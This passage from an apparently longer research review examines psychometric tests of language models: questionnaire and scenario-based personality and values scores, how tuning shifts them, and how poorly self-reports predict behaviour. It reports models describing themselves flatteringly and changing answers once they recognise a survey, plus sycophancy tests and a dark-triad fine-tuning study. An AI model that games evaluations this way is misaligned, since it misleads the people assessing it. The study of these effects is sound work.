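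18 of the 22 models also had raised scores on the inventory's Lie Scale, which is meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably. A habit of saying yes cannot explain both results. In the inventory's standard key, "yes" counts towards neuroticism on all 24 neuroticism questions, but "no" counts towards lying on six of the nine Lie Scale questions. The models must have answered "yes" to questions about worries and "no" to questions about small faults, which is not what one would expect if they always chose the most flattering answer.

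Fedorinina and colleagues attribute the raised Lie Scale scores to alignment training, but some of them may instead reflect truthful answers. For example, one question asks whether the respondent has ever been late for an appointment or work. A person who answers no is probably lying, but that answer may be true of a language model.

### Decisions instead of self-descriptions

The results change when the test questions describe a situation and offer a choice of actions. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind, TRAIT, in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* They started from the 71 items of the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, had GPT-4 expand them into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then wrote five everyday situations for each description. Each question has four actions to choose from, two that suit a person high in the trait and two that suit a person low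 in it. In a sample of 200 questions, two psychology professionals identified the intended level 97.5% of the time.

Lee and colleagues read the probabilities a model gives the four answer letters under two arrangements of the options, so that each letter stands for a "high" action once and a "low" action once. They average each action's probability across the two arrangements and record the most probable action. The score is the percentage of questions where that action is "high", so a model that ignores the questions should score about 50. Because only the top choice counts, a slight but consistent preference can push the score close to 0 or 100.

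TRAIT is steadier than the self-description tests, but its answers still often depend on option order. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the options for eight tuned models, the level of the answer changed on about 30% of TRAIT questions, compared with 62.0% of BFI items and 66.5% of Short Dark Triad items. Answers also changed on 37 to 40% of the questions in an earlier set of 8,000, which Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) generated with a language model. Those are yes/no questions about whether a statement is something the respondent would say.

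The table shows scores for five base models and the tuned versions their developers released, averaged over three wordings of the instructions. The tuned Mistral model is version 0.2 and the base model is version 0.1, so that pair is not strictly matched.

| Pair | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.2 → 60.4 | 55.1 → 47.2 | 53.2 → 76.2 | 33.9 → 38.9 |
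| Llama 3 8B | 74.9 → 57.7 | 48.4 → 34.6 | 71.5 → 76.6 | 21.7 → 35.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.6 → 49.3 | 41.3 → 31.7 | 73.8 → 72.4 | 18.2 → 35.6 |
| OLMo 7B | 56.7 → 62.1 | 56.1 → 44.5 | 55.7 → 66.7 | 40.2 → 33.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 66.5 → 70.4 | 55.0 → 42.1 | 58.5 → 70.5 | 29.2 → 32.3 |

Agreeableness rose in four of the five pairs, and conscientiousness rose clearly in OLMo (by 27 points) and Gemma (by 17). Those changes fit the questionnaire results. But extraversion, usually a welcome trait, fell in every pair. Openness fell in three pairs, and neuroticism rose in four. The rise in neuroticism is convincing only for Llama 3 and Mistral, where it appeared with all three wordings. For Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much smaller than the differences between wordings.

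Lee and colleagues report that tuning lowers neuroticism by an average of 4.5 points. But the scores they list for what appear to be the same four pairs (the table above without Gemma) show an average rise of about 7 points. The summary figure alone would suggest that tuning makes models calmer on TRAIT, but the individual scores mostly show the opposite.

An example from the test suggests why extraversion falls. A user walks to clear their mind, finds that inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. The options include starting solo walks and keeping the walks social. A helpful adviser would recommend walking alone because this user wants peace, and that answer counts as low extraversion. Post-training teaches models to attend to what the user wants, so the score may fall without the model becoming more reserved. Caution could similarly explain the rise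 in neuroticism, if the worried option is often also the careful one. This would need checking question by question.

Questionnaires and TRAIT thus give different directions of change for openness, extraversion and neuroticism. This is hard to explain if tuning moves a model along a single scale of social desirability on every test. It would make sense if tuned models had learnt to describe themselves flatteringly and, separately, to advise others carefully.

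### Values, and which stage of training changes them

Song and colleagues find a shift towards prosocial answers on values questionnaires too, using matched pairs of base and tuned models. Comparing such pairs does not show which part of post-training is responsible. To find out, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, post-trained four base models and tested them along the way. Two were from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

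They did not use a questionnaire such as the PVQ. Instead, they asked 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and its judgements agreed with the researchers' own on 92% of a sample of 100. Averaging these probabilities over a topic's questions gives the share of each stance. The drift is the difference between two points in training:

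drift = share of the stance after − share of the stance before

Instruction tuning changed the stances early, in a direction that depended on the training examples. Bhatia and colleagues compared WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and OpenAI's chatbots, with Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies written by a language model. In the smallest Llama model, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised support by 0.15. Since the neutral, support and opposition shares add up to 1, opposition must have fallen by 0.16.

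These shifts resemble the training data. Of the examples about immigration, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach a view on immigration. The chatbot that wrote the WildChat replies tended to avoid taking sides, and the model trained on them learned to do the same.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training, using two widely used sets of human and AI preferences, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They conclude that it causes minimal or no drift, but their figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut. The neutral share fell by 0.05 to 0.24 across all three topics and all three training methods. On immigration, the SimPO method raised support by 0.18, slightly more than the 0.15 that they count as an effect of supervised tuning on Alpaca. It seems fairer to say that preference training changed the stances less than the strongest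 supervised tuning did.

They explain the smaller effect by the data. In ordinary preference sets, the preferred reply and the rejected one usually take the same stance and differ in tone or length, so the model has little reason to change its views. To test this, they wrote a new set of 9,453 prompts, each with one reply that supported a position and one that opposed it, and trained the smallest Llama model to prefer the supportive replies. The three methods gave very different results on immigration:

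| Method | How it uses the preferences | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | trains a separate reward model, and penalises moving away from the supervised model | 0.00 |
| SimPO | has no such penalty, and largely stops once the preferred reply is ahead by a set margin | +0.15 |
| DPO | raises the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, compared with the supervised model | +0.53 |

The result for PPO follows from what the method maximises:

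average reward − β × (distance from the supervised model)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. When β is large, the penalty for this distance outweighs even a strong reward for changing stance. Bhatia and colleagues found larger drifts when they lowered β. Preference training can therefore change a model's values considerably, but whether it does depends on the contrast in the data and on the settings.

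Lee and colleagues gave the TRAIT personality test to Llama 2 7B and to Tulu 2, a model built on it, after supervised tuning and again after preference training with DPO. With the first wording of the instructions, supervised tuning raised agreeableness by 22.9 points and lowered neuroticism by 16.5 and psychopathy by 49.8. DPO then changed no trait by more than 2.7 points. They conclude that instruction tuning largely determines the personality scores and that preference training has only a marginal effect.

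Another pair in their data does not fit this conclusion. Zephyr is a tuned version of Mistral 7B, and its developers released versions from before and after DPO.

| Trait | Mistral 7B, base | After supervised tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 70.6 | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Agreeableness | 73.8 | 73.7 | 67.2 |
| Neuroticism | 18.2 | 23.1 | 40.0 |
| Psychopathy | 11.9 | 1.8 | 8.5 |

Here DPO moved openness, agreeableness and neuroticism further than supervised tuning had. Neuroticism rose by 11.9 to 21.2 points under all three prompt wordings, so the choice of wording is unlikely to explain the increase. Zephyr and Tulu 2 both used UltraFeedback for DPO, so the preference data alone cannot explain why only one of them changed.

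Lee and colleagues also tried to predict the changes from the training data. They trained a classifier on TRAIT to label examples as high or low in each trait, and applied it to the data used to train Tulu 2. In the supervised data, the balance of high and low examples matched the direction of the change in the model's score for seven of the eight traits, but not the size. Openness had by far the most lopsided data but fell by only 8.2 points, whereas psychopathy, with a slight imbalance, fell by 49.8. In UltraFeedback, preferred and rejected replies differed little on any trait, so Zephyr's rise in neuroticism has no obvious source in that data. The balance of traits in the training data may be part of the cause of the score changes, but the evidence is weak.

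Some differences in values scores come from whether a model reasons before answering, not from training. In *Value Portrait* (2025), a test of Schwartz's ten values, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 0.95 on benevolence with reasoning and 0.65 without it. Its universalism score, which reflects concern for all people and for nature, is 0.47 with reasoning and 0.32 without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one model with a switch for extended reasoning, so the written reasoning must account for the shift. The table in *Value Portrait* calls the version without reasoning the "base" model, but it is fully tuned.

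### Dark-triad scores and the midpoint

Li and colleagues also gave their models the Short Dark Triad, using the same method as for the BFI. GPT-3 scored 0.84 above the human average on psychopathy, and this comparison has shaped how people describe the model.

| Trait | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 3.13 | 3.54 | 3.26 | 3.19 | 2.96 |
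| Narcissism | 3.02 | 3.49 | 3.34 | 3.37 | 2.97 |
| Psychopathy | 2.93 | 2.51 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 2.09 |

A model that picked its answers at random would score 3.00 on all three traits, which is above the human average on each and 0.91 above it on psychopathy. GPT-3's three scores are within 0.13 of 3, and its five BFI scores are within 0.30. Its apparent psychopathy is therefore what one would expect from a model whose answers hardly depend on the statements. Li and colleagues also counted an answer as "agree" if the model just repeated the statement, which a base model is quite likely to do. That rule may have contributed to the slightly high Machiavellianism score.

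Their well-being results complicate this account. On the five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale, which runs from 5 to 35, GPT-3 scored 9.97, when random answers would average 20. On the eight-item Flourishing Scale it scored 21.32, against 32 for random answers, so it was clearly not choosing at random on these scales. But every item on both scales is positive, and without reverse-keyed items, the low scores could just as well come from a preference for the wording of the "disagree" options as from a gloomy self-description.

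The tuned models scored lower than GPT-3 on psychopathy but higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism. Li and colleagues suggest that tuned models may behave well on the surface and still convey insincerity and pretentiousness. A habit of agreeing could account for part of the rise. In the Short Dark Triad, none of the nine Machiavellianism items is reverse-keyed, compared with three of the nine narcissism items and two of the nine psychopathy items. A response bias b therefore adds:

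- b to the Machiavellianism score
- b × (6 − 3)/9 = 0.33b to the narcissism score
- b × (7 − 2)/9 = 0.56b to the psychopathy score

InstructGPT scored 0.41 higher than GPT-3 on Machiavellianism. If that difference came entirely from a stronger tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, narcissism should have risen by 0.14 and psychopathy by 0.23. Instead, narcissism rose by 0.47 and psychopathy fell by 0.42, so InstructGPT must also have responded to what the statements were about.

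The wording of the statements may explain why the three traits moved in different directions. Many Machiavellianism items can be read as prudent advice. When Li and colleagues asked Llama 2's chat model whether one must get important people on one's side, whatever it takes, it slightly agreed and explained that such support can be crucial for achieving a goal. Several narcissism items describe confidence or leadership. Psychopathy items more often mention revenge or cruelty, which safety training directly discourages. Psychopathy also had the lowest of the three starting scores in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), although a starting score doesn't show the effect of tuning.

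TRAIT allows a closer look at whether base models merely sit near the midpoint. Suppose that a model answers a share g of the questions without regard to their content, and that on the rest it would score t. Its overall score is then:

score = 50g + t(1 − g)

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions at random (g = 0.8) and would score 10 on the rest (t = 10). Its overall score is 42. If tuning lowers g to 0.2 and t stays the same, the score drops to 18. The model then appears to have much weaker dark-triad traits, although its preferences on the questions it actually responds to have not changed. This can explain only scores that move away from 50, because answering fewer questions at random never brings a score closer to 50.

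| Pair | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49.7 → 24.5 | 54.7 → 23.4 | 60.1 → 39.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.7 → 29.9 | 42.1 → 19.4 | 48.1 → 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 34.8 → 18.9 | 40.6 → 24.8 | 46.4 → 29.8 | 16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.4 → 15.6 | 18.6 → 12.7 | 11.9 → 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8 → 18.3 | 17.5 → 11.8 | 16.9 → 10.6 | 4.8 |

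All 15 scores fell after tuning, so Machiavellianism and narcissism moved in the opposite direction on this test from what Li and colleagues found. The large falls were in the three models whose base scores were nearest to 50. OLMo's Big Five scores are also mostly close to 50, so less random answering after tuning could explain most of its change. This explanation is less clear for Llama 2, because its base model chose the conscientious action on about three questions in four and so was responding to the content of at least some questions.

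The base versions of Mistral and Llama 3 were far from the midpoint, rejecting the dark option on roughly four questions in five. Their average dark-triad scores of about 18 were lower than those of the tuned OLMo, Llama 2 and Gemma models, which ranged from 24 to 29, so a low score on this kind of test doesn't require post-training. Base models continue text, and online replies to people asking for advice seldom recommend cruelty. Tuning lowered these two models' scores by only 5 or 6 points, but the falls were more similar across the model families as a proportion of the starting score, at between a quarter and a half.

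Less random answering cannot explain the changes in neuroticism and openness. In Llama 3, neuroticism rose from 21.7 to 35.8 and openness fell from 74.9 to 57.7, both towards 50, while dark-triad scores moved further from 50. Tuning must have changed which answers the model tends to give on neuroticism and openness items.

Averaging also hides some large differences between prompts. With two of the three wordings, the tuned OLMo model chose the psychopathic action on about 22% of the questions. With the third, it chose that action on 74%, more often than its base model did (60%). Researchers who used only the third wording could therefore have reported that tuning makes OLMo more psychopathic.

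### Moving dark-triad scores on purpose

Experiments that train a model further show more directly how tuning can change dark-triad scores. Li and colleagues collected 4,318 answers to BFI items from models whose agreeableness was above the human average and whose neuroticism was below it. They had GPT-3.5 write an opposite answer to each one, then used DPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to prefer the originals. The training data contained no dark-triad items, but Machiavellianism fell from 3.31 to 2.16, narcissism from 3.36 to 2.52 and psychopathy from 2.69 to 1.93.

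This is some of the best evidence that the questionnaires share a common dimension for language models, because training on pleasant answers to one questionnaire produced pleasant answers to another. The result also agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference training has a strong effect when the preferred and rejected replies clearly disagree. A new habit of disagreeing with statements could also have lowered the scores, but by the calculation above it would have lowered narcissism only a third as much as Machiavellianism, whereas narcissism actually fell nearly three quarters as much.

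*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* found that fine-tuning on Machiavellian material raised all three dark-triad scores, the reverse of what training on pleasant answers had done. Machiavellianism rose from 2.73 to 4.22, narcissism from 2.65 to 3.60, and psychopathy from 2.16 to 3.86. The paper uses "base" for the models before this fine-tuning, which may not be base models in the sense used here.

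A prompt alone can sometimes change scores as much as tuning does. By default, GPT-4 chose the psychopathic action on 0.3% of the TRAIT questions. When Lee and colleagues instructed it to act as someone high in psychopathy, it chose that action on 37.3%, 80.0% or 99.7% of them, depending on which of three wordings they used. So despite its near-zero default score, GPT-4 can still identify the psychopathic action and choose it when prompted.

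## Do the changed answers carry over to what the model does?

Tuning makes most models' questionnaire answers steadier and more flattering, but a chatbot's replies matter more to its users than its self-ratings. Personality psychologists distinguish self-reports from ratings by other people and from records of what a person does. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that questionnaire studies of language models necessarily rely on self-reports. To find out whether tuning changes replies in the same way as questionnaire answers, researchers need to measure both in the same matched pairs of base and tuned models. Song and colleagues (2025) did this for four pairs.

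### Questionnaire scores and reply scores

Song and colleagues took questionnaire scores from established tests, including the PVQ-40 for values and the BFI-44 for personality. For the replies, they used Value Portrait, which contains 104 real queries with five possible replies each. The queries come from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. In one, someone is unsure whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

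To work out which values a reply expresses, the developers of Value Portrait had 681 people fill in short questionnaires and rate how similar the replies were to their own thinking. If people with high benevolence scores tended to identify with a reply (a correlation of at least 0.30), it counts as a benevolent reply. A model's reply score for a value v is then:

score(v) = average over queries of [average of log P(reply | query) over the replies that express v]

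This method doesn't require asking the model about itself or having a second model judge its output. But the replies are fixed, so the model might never write anything like them. Song and colleagues checked this by sampling ten of the model's own replies to each query and ranking them by probability alongside the five prepared ones. The most probable of the five had a median rank of 4 out of 15, so at least one prepared reply was usually plausible for the model to write.

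In eight tuned models, the PVQ-40 and a shorter version of it ranked the ten values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but the PVQ-40 and the reply scores correlated at only 0.31. For personality, the BFI-44 correlated at 0.77 with its short version and at 0.26 with the reply scores. The gap means something because people's questionnaire scores helped to predict which replies they identified with, even for people whose data the researchers had not used to work out what each reply expresses.

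### Four matched pairs

To compare base and tuned models, Song and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a model's item scores comes from the value that each item targets:

η² = (variation between the averages of the ten values) / (total variation between the items)

η² would be 1 if a model gave the same score to every item measuring the same value, such as 6 for every benevolence item and 2 for every power item. If the answers had nothing to do with values, η² would still average 9/39 = 0.231 for 40 items and 10 values, because small groups of items differ by chance.

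They then rewrote the items to make the target less obvious. For example, an item about following rules even when no one is watching became one about waiting at a red light at an empty intersection at 3 a.m. The table shows η² for both versions. The last column compares the order of the ten values in the base and tuned models' PVQ-40 profiles. A value of 1 means the order is the same.

| Pair | Original items, base → tuned | Reworded items, base → tuned | Rank correlation, base and tuned |
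|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.485 → 0.642 | 0.476 → 0.367 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.194 → 0.523 | 0.457 → 0.546 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.490 → 0.748 | 0.463 → 0.449 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.499 → 0.540 | 0.417 → 0.425 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.417 → 0.613 | 0.453 → 0.447 | |

η² rose in every pair on the original items, but its average hardly changed on the reworded ones. Tuning therefore seems to tie a model's answers more closely to the target value only when the item makes that value easy to recognise.

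The evidence comes from only four pairs of models from two developers. The gain was larger on the original items than on the reworded ones in all four pairs, which would happen by chance 1 time in 16 if the wording made no difference (p = 0.0625, the lowest value four pairs can give). The Qwen3 pair barely changed on either version. Gemma 3 4B gained the most, because its base model's answers to the original items were no better organised by value than a random grouping. The pattern remains without that pair, with an average gain of 0.152 on the original items and −0.038 on the reworded ones.

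The other three base models already had an η² of about 0.49, twice the chance level. The order of values in their profiles changed little after tuning, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.88. A preference for certain option numbers probably doesn't explain this, because a preference that applied equally to every item would not rank the values. In these three pairs, much of the profile existed before post-training. The low correlation for Gemma 3 4B is less informative because its base model had hardly any profile.

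### Ratings and replies move in different directions

Tuning raised the questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons (three scores in each of four model pairs), by an average of 0.88 points. The increases varied widely in size, and one was only 0.003 points. The benevolence and universalism scores barely changed in Qwen2.5 7B, but both rose by more than two points on a six-point scale in Gemma 3 4B. The matching reply scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero.

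This comparison puts the reply scores at a slight disadvantage. The PVQ-40 has no reverse-keyed items, so response bias alone could raise its scores, whereas Song and colleagues standardised the reply scores, which removes any general rise.

They also made a fairer comparison. They standardised both profiles, subtracted the base model's from the tuned model's, and compared the two sets of changes, a and b, across the ten values:

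cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

A cosine of 1 means the same values rose and fell on both measures, 0 means the changes were unrelated, and −1 means they were opposite. The cosine between a pair's questionnaire changes and its reply changes ranged from −0.30 to 0.14 and averaged −0.10. The reply changes of different pairs, however, resembled each other, with an average cosine of 0.78. Tuning therefore shifted the replies in a fairly consistent direction, but the questionnaire changes did not predict that direction.

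It is less certain that this shared shift concerns values. Every model scored the same fixed replies, and the log probability of a whole reply falls as the reply gets longer. If tuning changed the probability that models give to long or informal replies, the same values could rise and fall in every pair because of the replies' length or style. In the eight tuned models, the gap between questionnaires and replies remained when the researchers averaged the log probabilities per token. They do not report this check for the changes within the matched pairs.

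If tuning gave a model a character that governed both its self-ratings and its replies, the two should match more closely after tuning. For values, the average rank correlation between questionnaire and reply profiles was 0.318 before tuning and 0.339 after. For personality, it fell from 0.525 to 0.275, although a ranking of only five traits is a coarse measure.

### Recognising what an item tests

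Song and colleagues suggest that tuned models detect what an item measures and give the approved answer. "Has a forgiving nature", for example, clearly describes agreeableness. A model trained to favour agreeable answers can rate all such items highly, and its answers will look like a consistent trait. A query about a cinema outing doesn't indicate which trait is being measured, so the learned answer doesn't apply.

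To test the recognition step, they showed seven of the models each item with the definition of a trait or value and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when a model picks out all the right items and no wrong ones. The average score was 0.69 for the PVQ-40, 0.83 for the BFI-44 and 0.09 for the queries and replies in Value Portrait.

Rewording the items also weakened the structure of the answers in the full set of eight tuned models. On the BFI-44, η² fell from 0.492 to 0.241 and dropped in every model. On the PVQ-40, it fell from 0.526 to 0.432 and dropped in five of the eight (p = 0.078). Answers to the reworded questionnaires also agreed somewhat better with the reply scores, at 0.42 for values and 0.46 for personality, as would be expected if recognisable wording had been making the answers less consistent with the models' other behaviour.

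Two results fit the explanation less well. The models recognised the BFI-44's traits more easily than the PVQ-40's values, so tuning should have raised η² at least as much on the BFI-44. Instead, the average across the matched pairs fell from 0.379 to 0.361, with a rise of 0.277 in Gemma 3 27B and a fall of 0.362 in Qwen3 30B. Rewording the items also only partly hid what they measured, lowering F1 from 0.70 to 0.63 on the PVQ-40 and from 0.85 to 0.68 on the BFI-44. Part of the drop in η² after rewording may instead have come from the new items describing particular acts. A person can be forgiving in general and still not meet a friend for coffee a week after being badly let down. Giving the reworded items to people would show how much the rewording lowers consistency when respondents really have traits.

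An earlier paper by Salecha and colleagues, *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how obvious the test was without changing the items. It gave chatbots a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. As the batch grew from 1 question to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Its scores on the five traits changed by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. When the batch grew from 1 question to 10, the change was 0.98 standard deviations in Llama 3 and only 0.18 in Llama 2.

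Given five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answer to a single question about as much as showing it five questions at once. With only one question, the model had no earlier answers to match, so a tendency to keep its answers consistent can't explain that change. When Salecha and colleagues reverse-keyed every item, the shift fell by roughly half, to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree can't explain all of it.

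With one question per prompt, GPT-4's five scores were all within 0.64 of the midpoint of 3. The model may have switched from giving noncommittal answers to answering as a survey respondent would, rather than distorting a profile it already had. That would not explain why the answers shifted in the desirable direction. Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* reports that the researchers attribute the direction to the last step of training, in which people choose the replies they prefer. This is plausible, but the researchers tested no base models, and a base model could also have learned from human writing which answers people like to give.

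### Tasks instead of ratings

Han and colleagues set 12 tuned models tasks that psychologists use to study behaviour:

- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards win points and bad ones lose them.
- **Social bias:** it matches names typical of different social groups with positive or negative words.
- **Honesty:** it answers factual questions and states its confidence, then reviews the answer and states its confidence again. One score compares the first confidence rating with the model's accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.
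- **Sycophancy:** it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

For each task, earlier research on people suggests which traits should go with which behaviour. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, where chance would give 50%. Larger models did better. Counting all links, significant or not, the share in the expected direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, though only Qwen3's share was clearly above chance.

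These numbers are weaker evidence against a trait than they seem. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, testing whether small changes in its self-ratings across prompts, temperatures and repeated runs were related to changes in its behaviour. A model that always rated itself cautious and always played cautiously would show no link, because neither score would vary. Studies of people instead compare different individuals. Han and colleagues also did not test base models on the tasks, so the results can't show whether tuning brought self-ratings and behaviour closer together.

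### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Some of the same researchers later asked whether the Big Five was the wrong instrument, since even in people, broad traits seldom correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) instead used the theory of planned behaviour, a social psychology framework for measuring attitudes and intentions towards one specific act. An item might ask whether the respondent intends to flip cards carefully in a given card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

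Eleven models answered these questions and did similar versions of the four tasks, either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The last two columns show how consistent each measure was between the two arrangements.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Self-report with itself | Behaviour with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
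| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Without the bias task, the average correlation within one conversation was 0.40, which is in the human range. Under the same conditions, only 3 of 88 correlations for the Big Five were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

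A link between questionnaire answers and task behavior within one conversation need not come from a disposition, because the model can see its earlier answers while it does the task. Each questionnaire also presented one of two contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt the policy they had just evaluated. This probably explains the sycophancy result, since the link vanished when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive overall correlation then.

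Noise in both scores limits how strong these correlations can be. Treating the last two columns as reliabilities gives these limits:

- honesty: √(0.81 × 0.45) = 0.60
- risk-taking: √(0.23 × 0.41) = 0.31
- implicit bias: √(0.52 × 0.98) = 0.71

The correlation of 0.53 for honesty is close to its limit, and the correlation for implicit bias is also close to its limit in magnitude. Sycophantic behaviour was itself inconsistent, so no questionnaire could have predicted it. The problem on that task lies at least as much in the behaviour as in the self-report.

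The negative result for bias means that a model gave more stereotyped answers under the conditions where its stated intention to avoid bias was stronger. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try to suppress a prejudice and show it anyway. Whatever the cause, anyone who relied on the stated intention would predict the wrong behaviour.

Giving the models characters, using 30 different descriptions, made their self-reports agree better between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but it did not restore the link in any of the nine models that had lost it. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its agreeableness score but changed its sycophancy little, and not consistently across three ways of writing the prompt. Song and colleagues compared the effects of demographic descriptions, such as an age group or a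 political leaning, with differences between groups in a European survey. The changes in PVQ-40 scores resembled the human differences, with an average cosine of 0.60, but the changes in reply scores did not (−0.03).

### Comparing self-descriptions with outside ratings

Comparing different models avoids the problem of a single model that hardly varies. Contreras compared 25 models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using questions about habits on which chatbots are known to differ. Each model answered the 300 questionnaire items 30 times. Each also answered 20 ordinary user requests five times, which gave 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all 2,500 on the same five traits as the questionnaire, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

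The average correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain this low correlation, because they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, and they correlated at 0.51 with the language models' ratings. The human raters agreed most about guardedness, a trait that covers caution and refusals, but their ratings of it correlated at −0.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters placed it slightly above average.

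Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-descriptions and human ratings, though with only 25 models the interval is wide and includes zero. Correlations with measures taken directly from the text were lower, at 0.12 for the number of words a model wrote and 0.35 for how often it offered further help. The self-descriptions may reflect how often models add things nobody asked for more than how long their replies are.

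Language models may be unreliable judges of whether a self-description is accurate. For responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but at 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who used only the language models as raters would have concluded that self-reports work quite well for this trait.

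### Situational judgment tests

In situational judgment tests, as in TRAIT, respondents choose what to do in a described situation. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned items from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 tests of this kind, each a request for advice with two opposing courses of action. The models answered in their own words but had to choose one course, and another model recorded the choice. Ten people also chose between the two actions in each case.

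All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half of the time. The researchers used only cases on which people disagreed, to avoid those with an obviously right answer. The contrast is therefore less striking than it sounds, because people were fairly evenly split on these cases, and a 3 on a seven-point scale need not correspond to any particular share of impulsive advice. The rankings are more telling, because a model's self-rating often failed to predict how impulsive its advice was relative to that of other models.

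Even where people split evenly, a model's repeated advice favoured the same action more than 90% of the time on average, and ten models from different families agreed with each other at least 83% of the time. So these models have stable tendencies in particular situations, and share many of them, but their self-ratings predict those tendencies poorly.

How consistently such a tendency holds across situations differs by trait. Lee and colleagues compared models' answers across the five situations that TRAIT has for each description of a person. For agreeableness, eight tuned models chose the same level in all five situations for only 11.7% of the descriptions, and split two to three for 51.9%. Independent coin tosses would give 6.3% and 62.5%. The models were much more consistent on narcissism, choosing the same level in all five situations for 61.2% of the descriptions. A high or low average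 on agreeableness may therefore depend heavily on which situations the test includes.

Contreras also wrote scenario questions, and the 25 models' rankings on these were unrelated to their rankings on the direct statements (average correlation −0.07). Using scenarios does not by itself make a test valid, so a scenario test needs checking against other behaviour just as a questionnaire does.

Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) attempted such a check in *Measure what Matters*. Experts, including psychologists, wrote 20 situations from police work, each with six possible actions, one for each HEXACO trait, and a language model expanded them into a larger set. The researchers then had models, mainly a small tuned Gemma 3, answer as a range of invented police officers. The trait scores were stable over repeated runs and predicted results on two other tests better than scores from a HEXACO-style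 questionnaire did. These tests were TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and EmoBench, which measures emotional understanding. However, the differences in scores came from the officers' descriptions. The study therefore shows that an assigned character can affect several kinds of test at once, but not that the model has such traits when the prompt assigns no character, a condition Yost and colleagues call the "base model".

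## Does a base model answer consistently when the prompt says who is speaking?

A description of the speaker, like those Yost and colleagues gave their tuned model, may matter even more for a base model, because a bare questionnaire doesn't indicate whether the respondent is, say, a shy student or a talkative salesman. If the model spreads its predictions over many possible respondents, its answers will look erratic even if each of them would answer consistently.

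### A mixture of two consistent speakers

Suppose that a base model has learned from the writing of two equally common kinds of people. Outgoing people agree with "is talkative" and disagree with "is quiet", reserved people do the reverse, and both kinds stick to this pattern 90% of the time (all these numbers are made up). With no sign of who is speaking, the probability of agreeing with "is talkative" is:

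(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5

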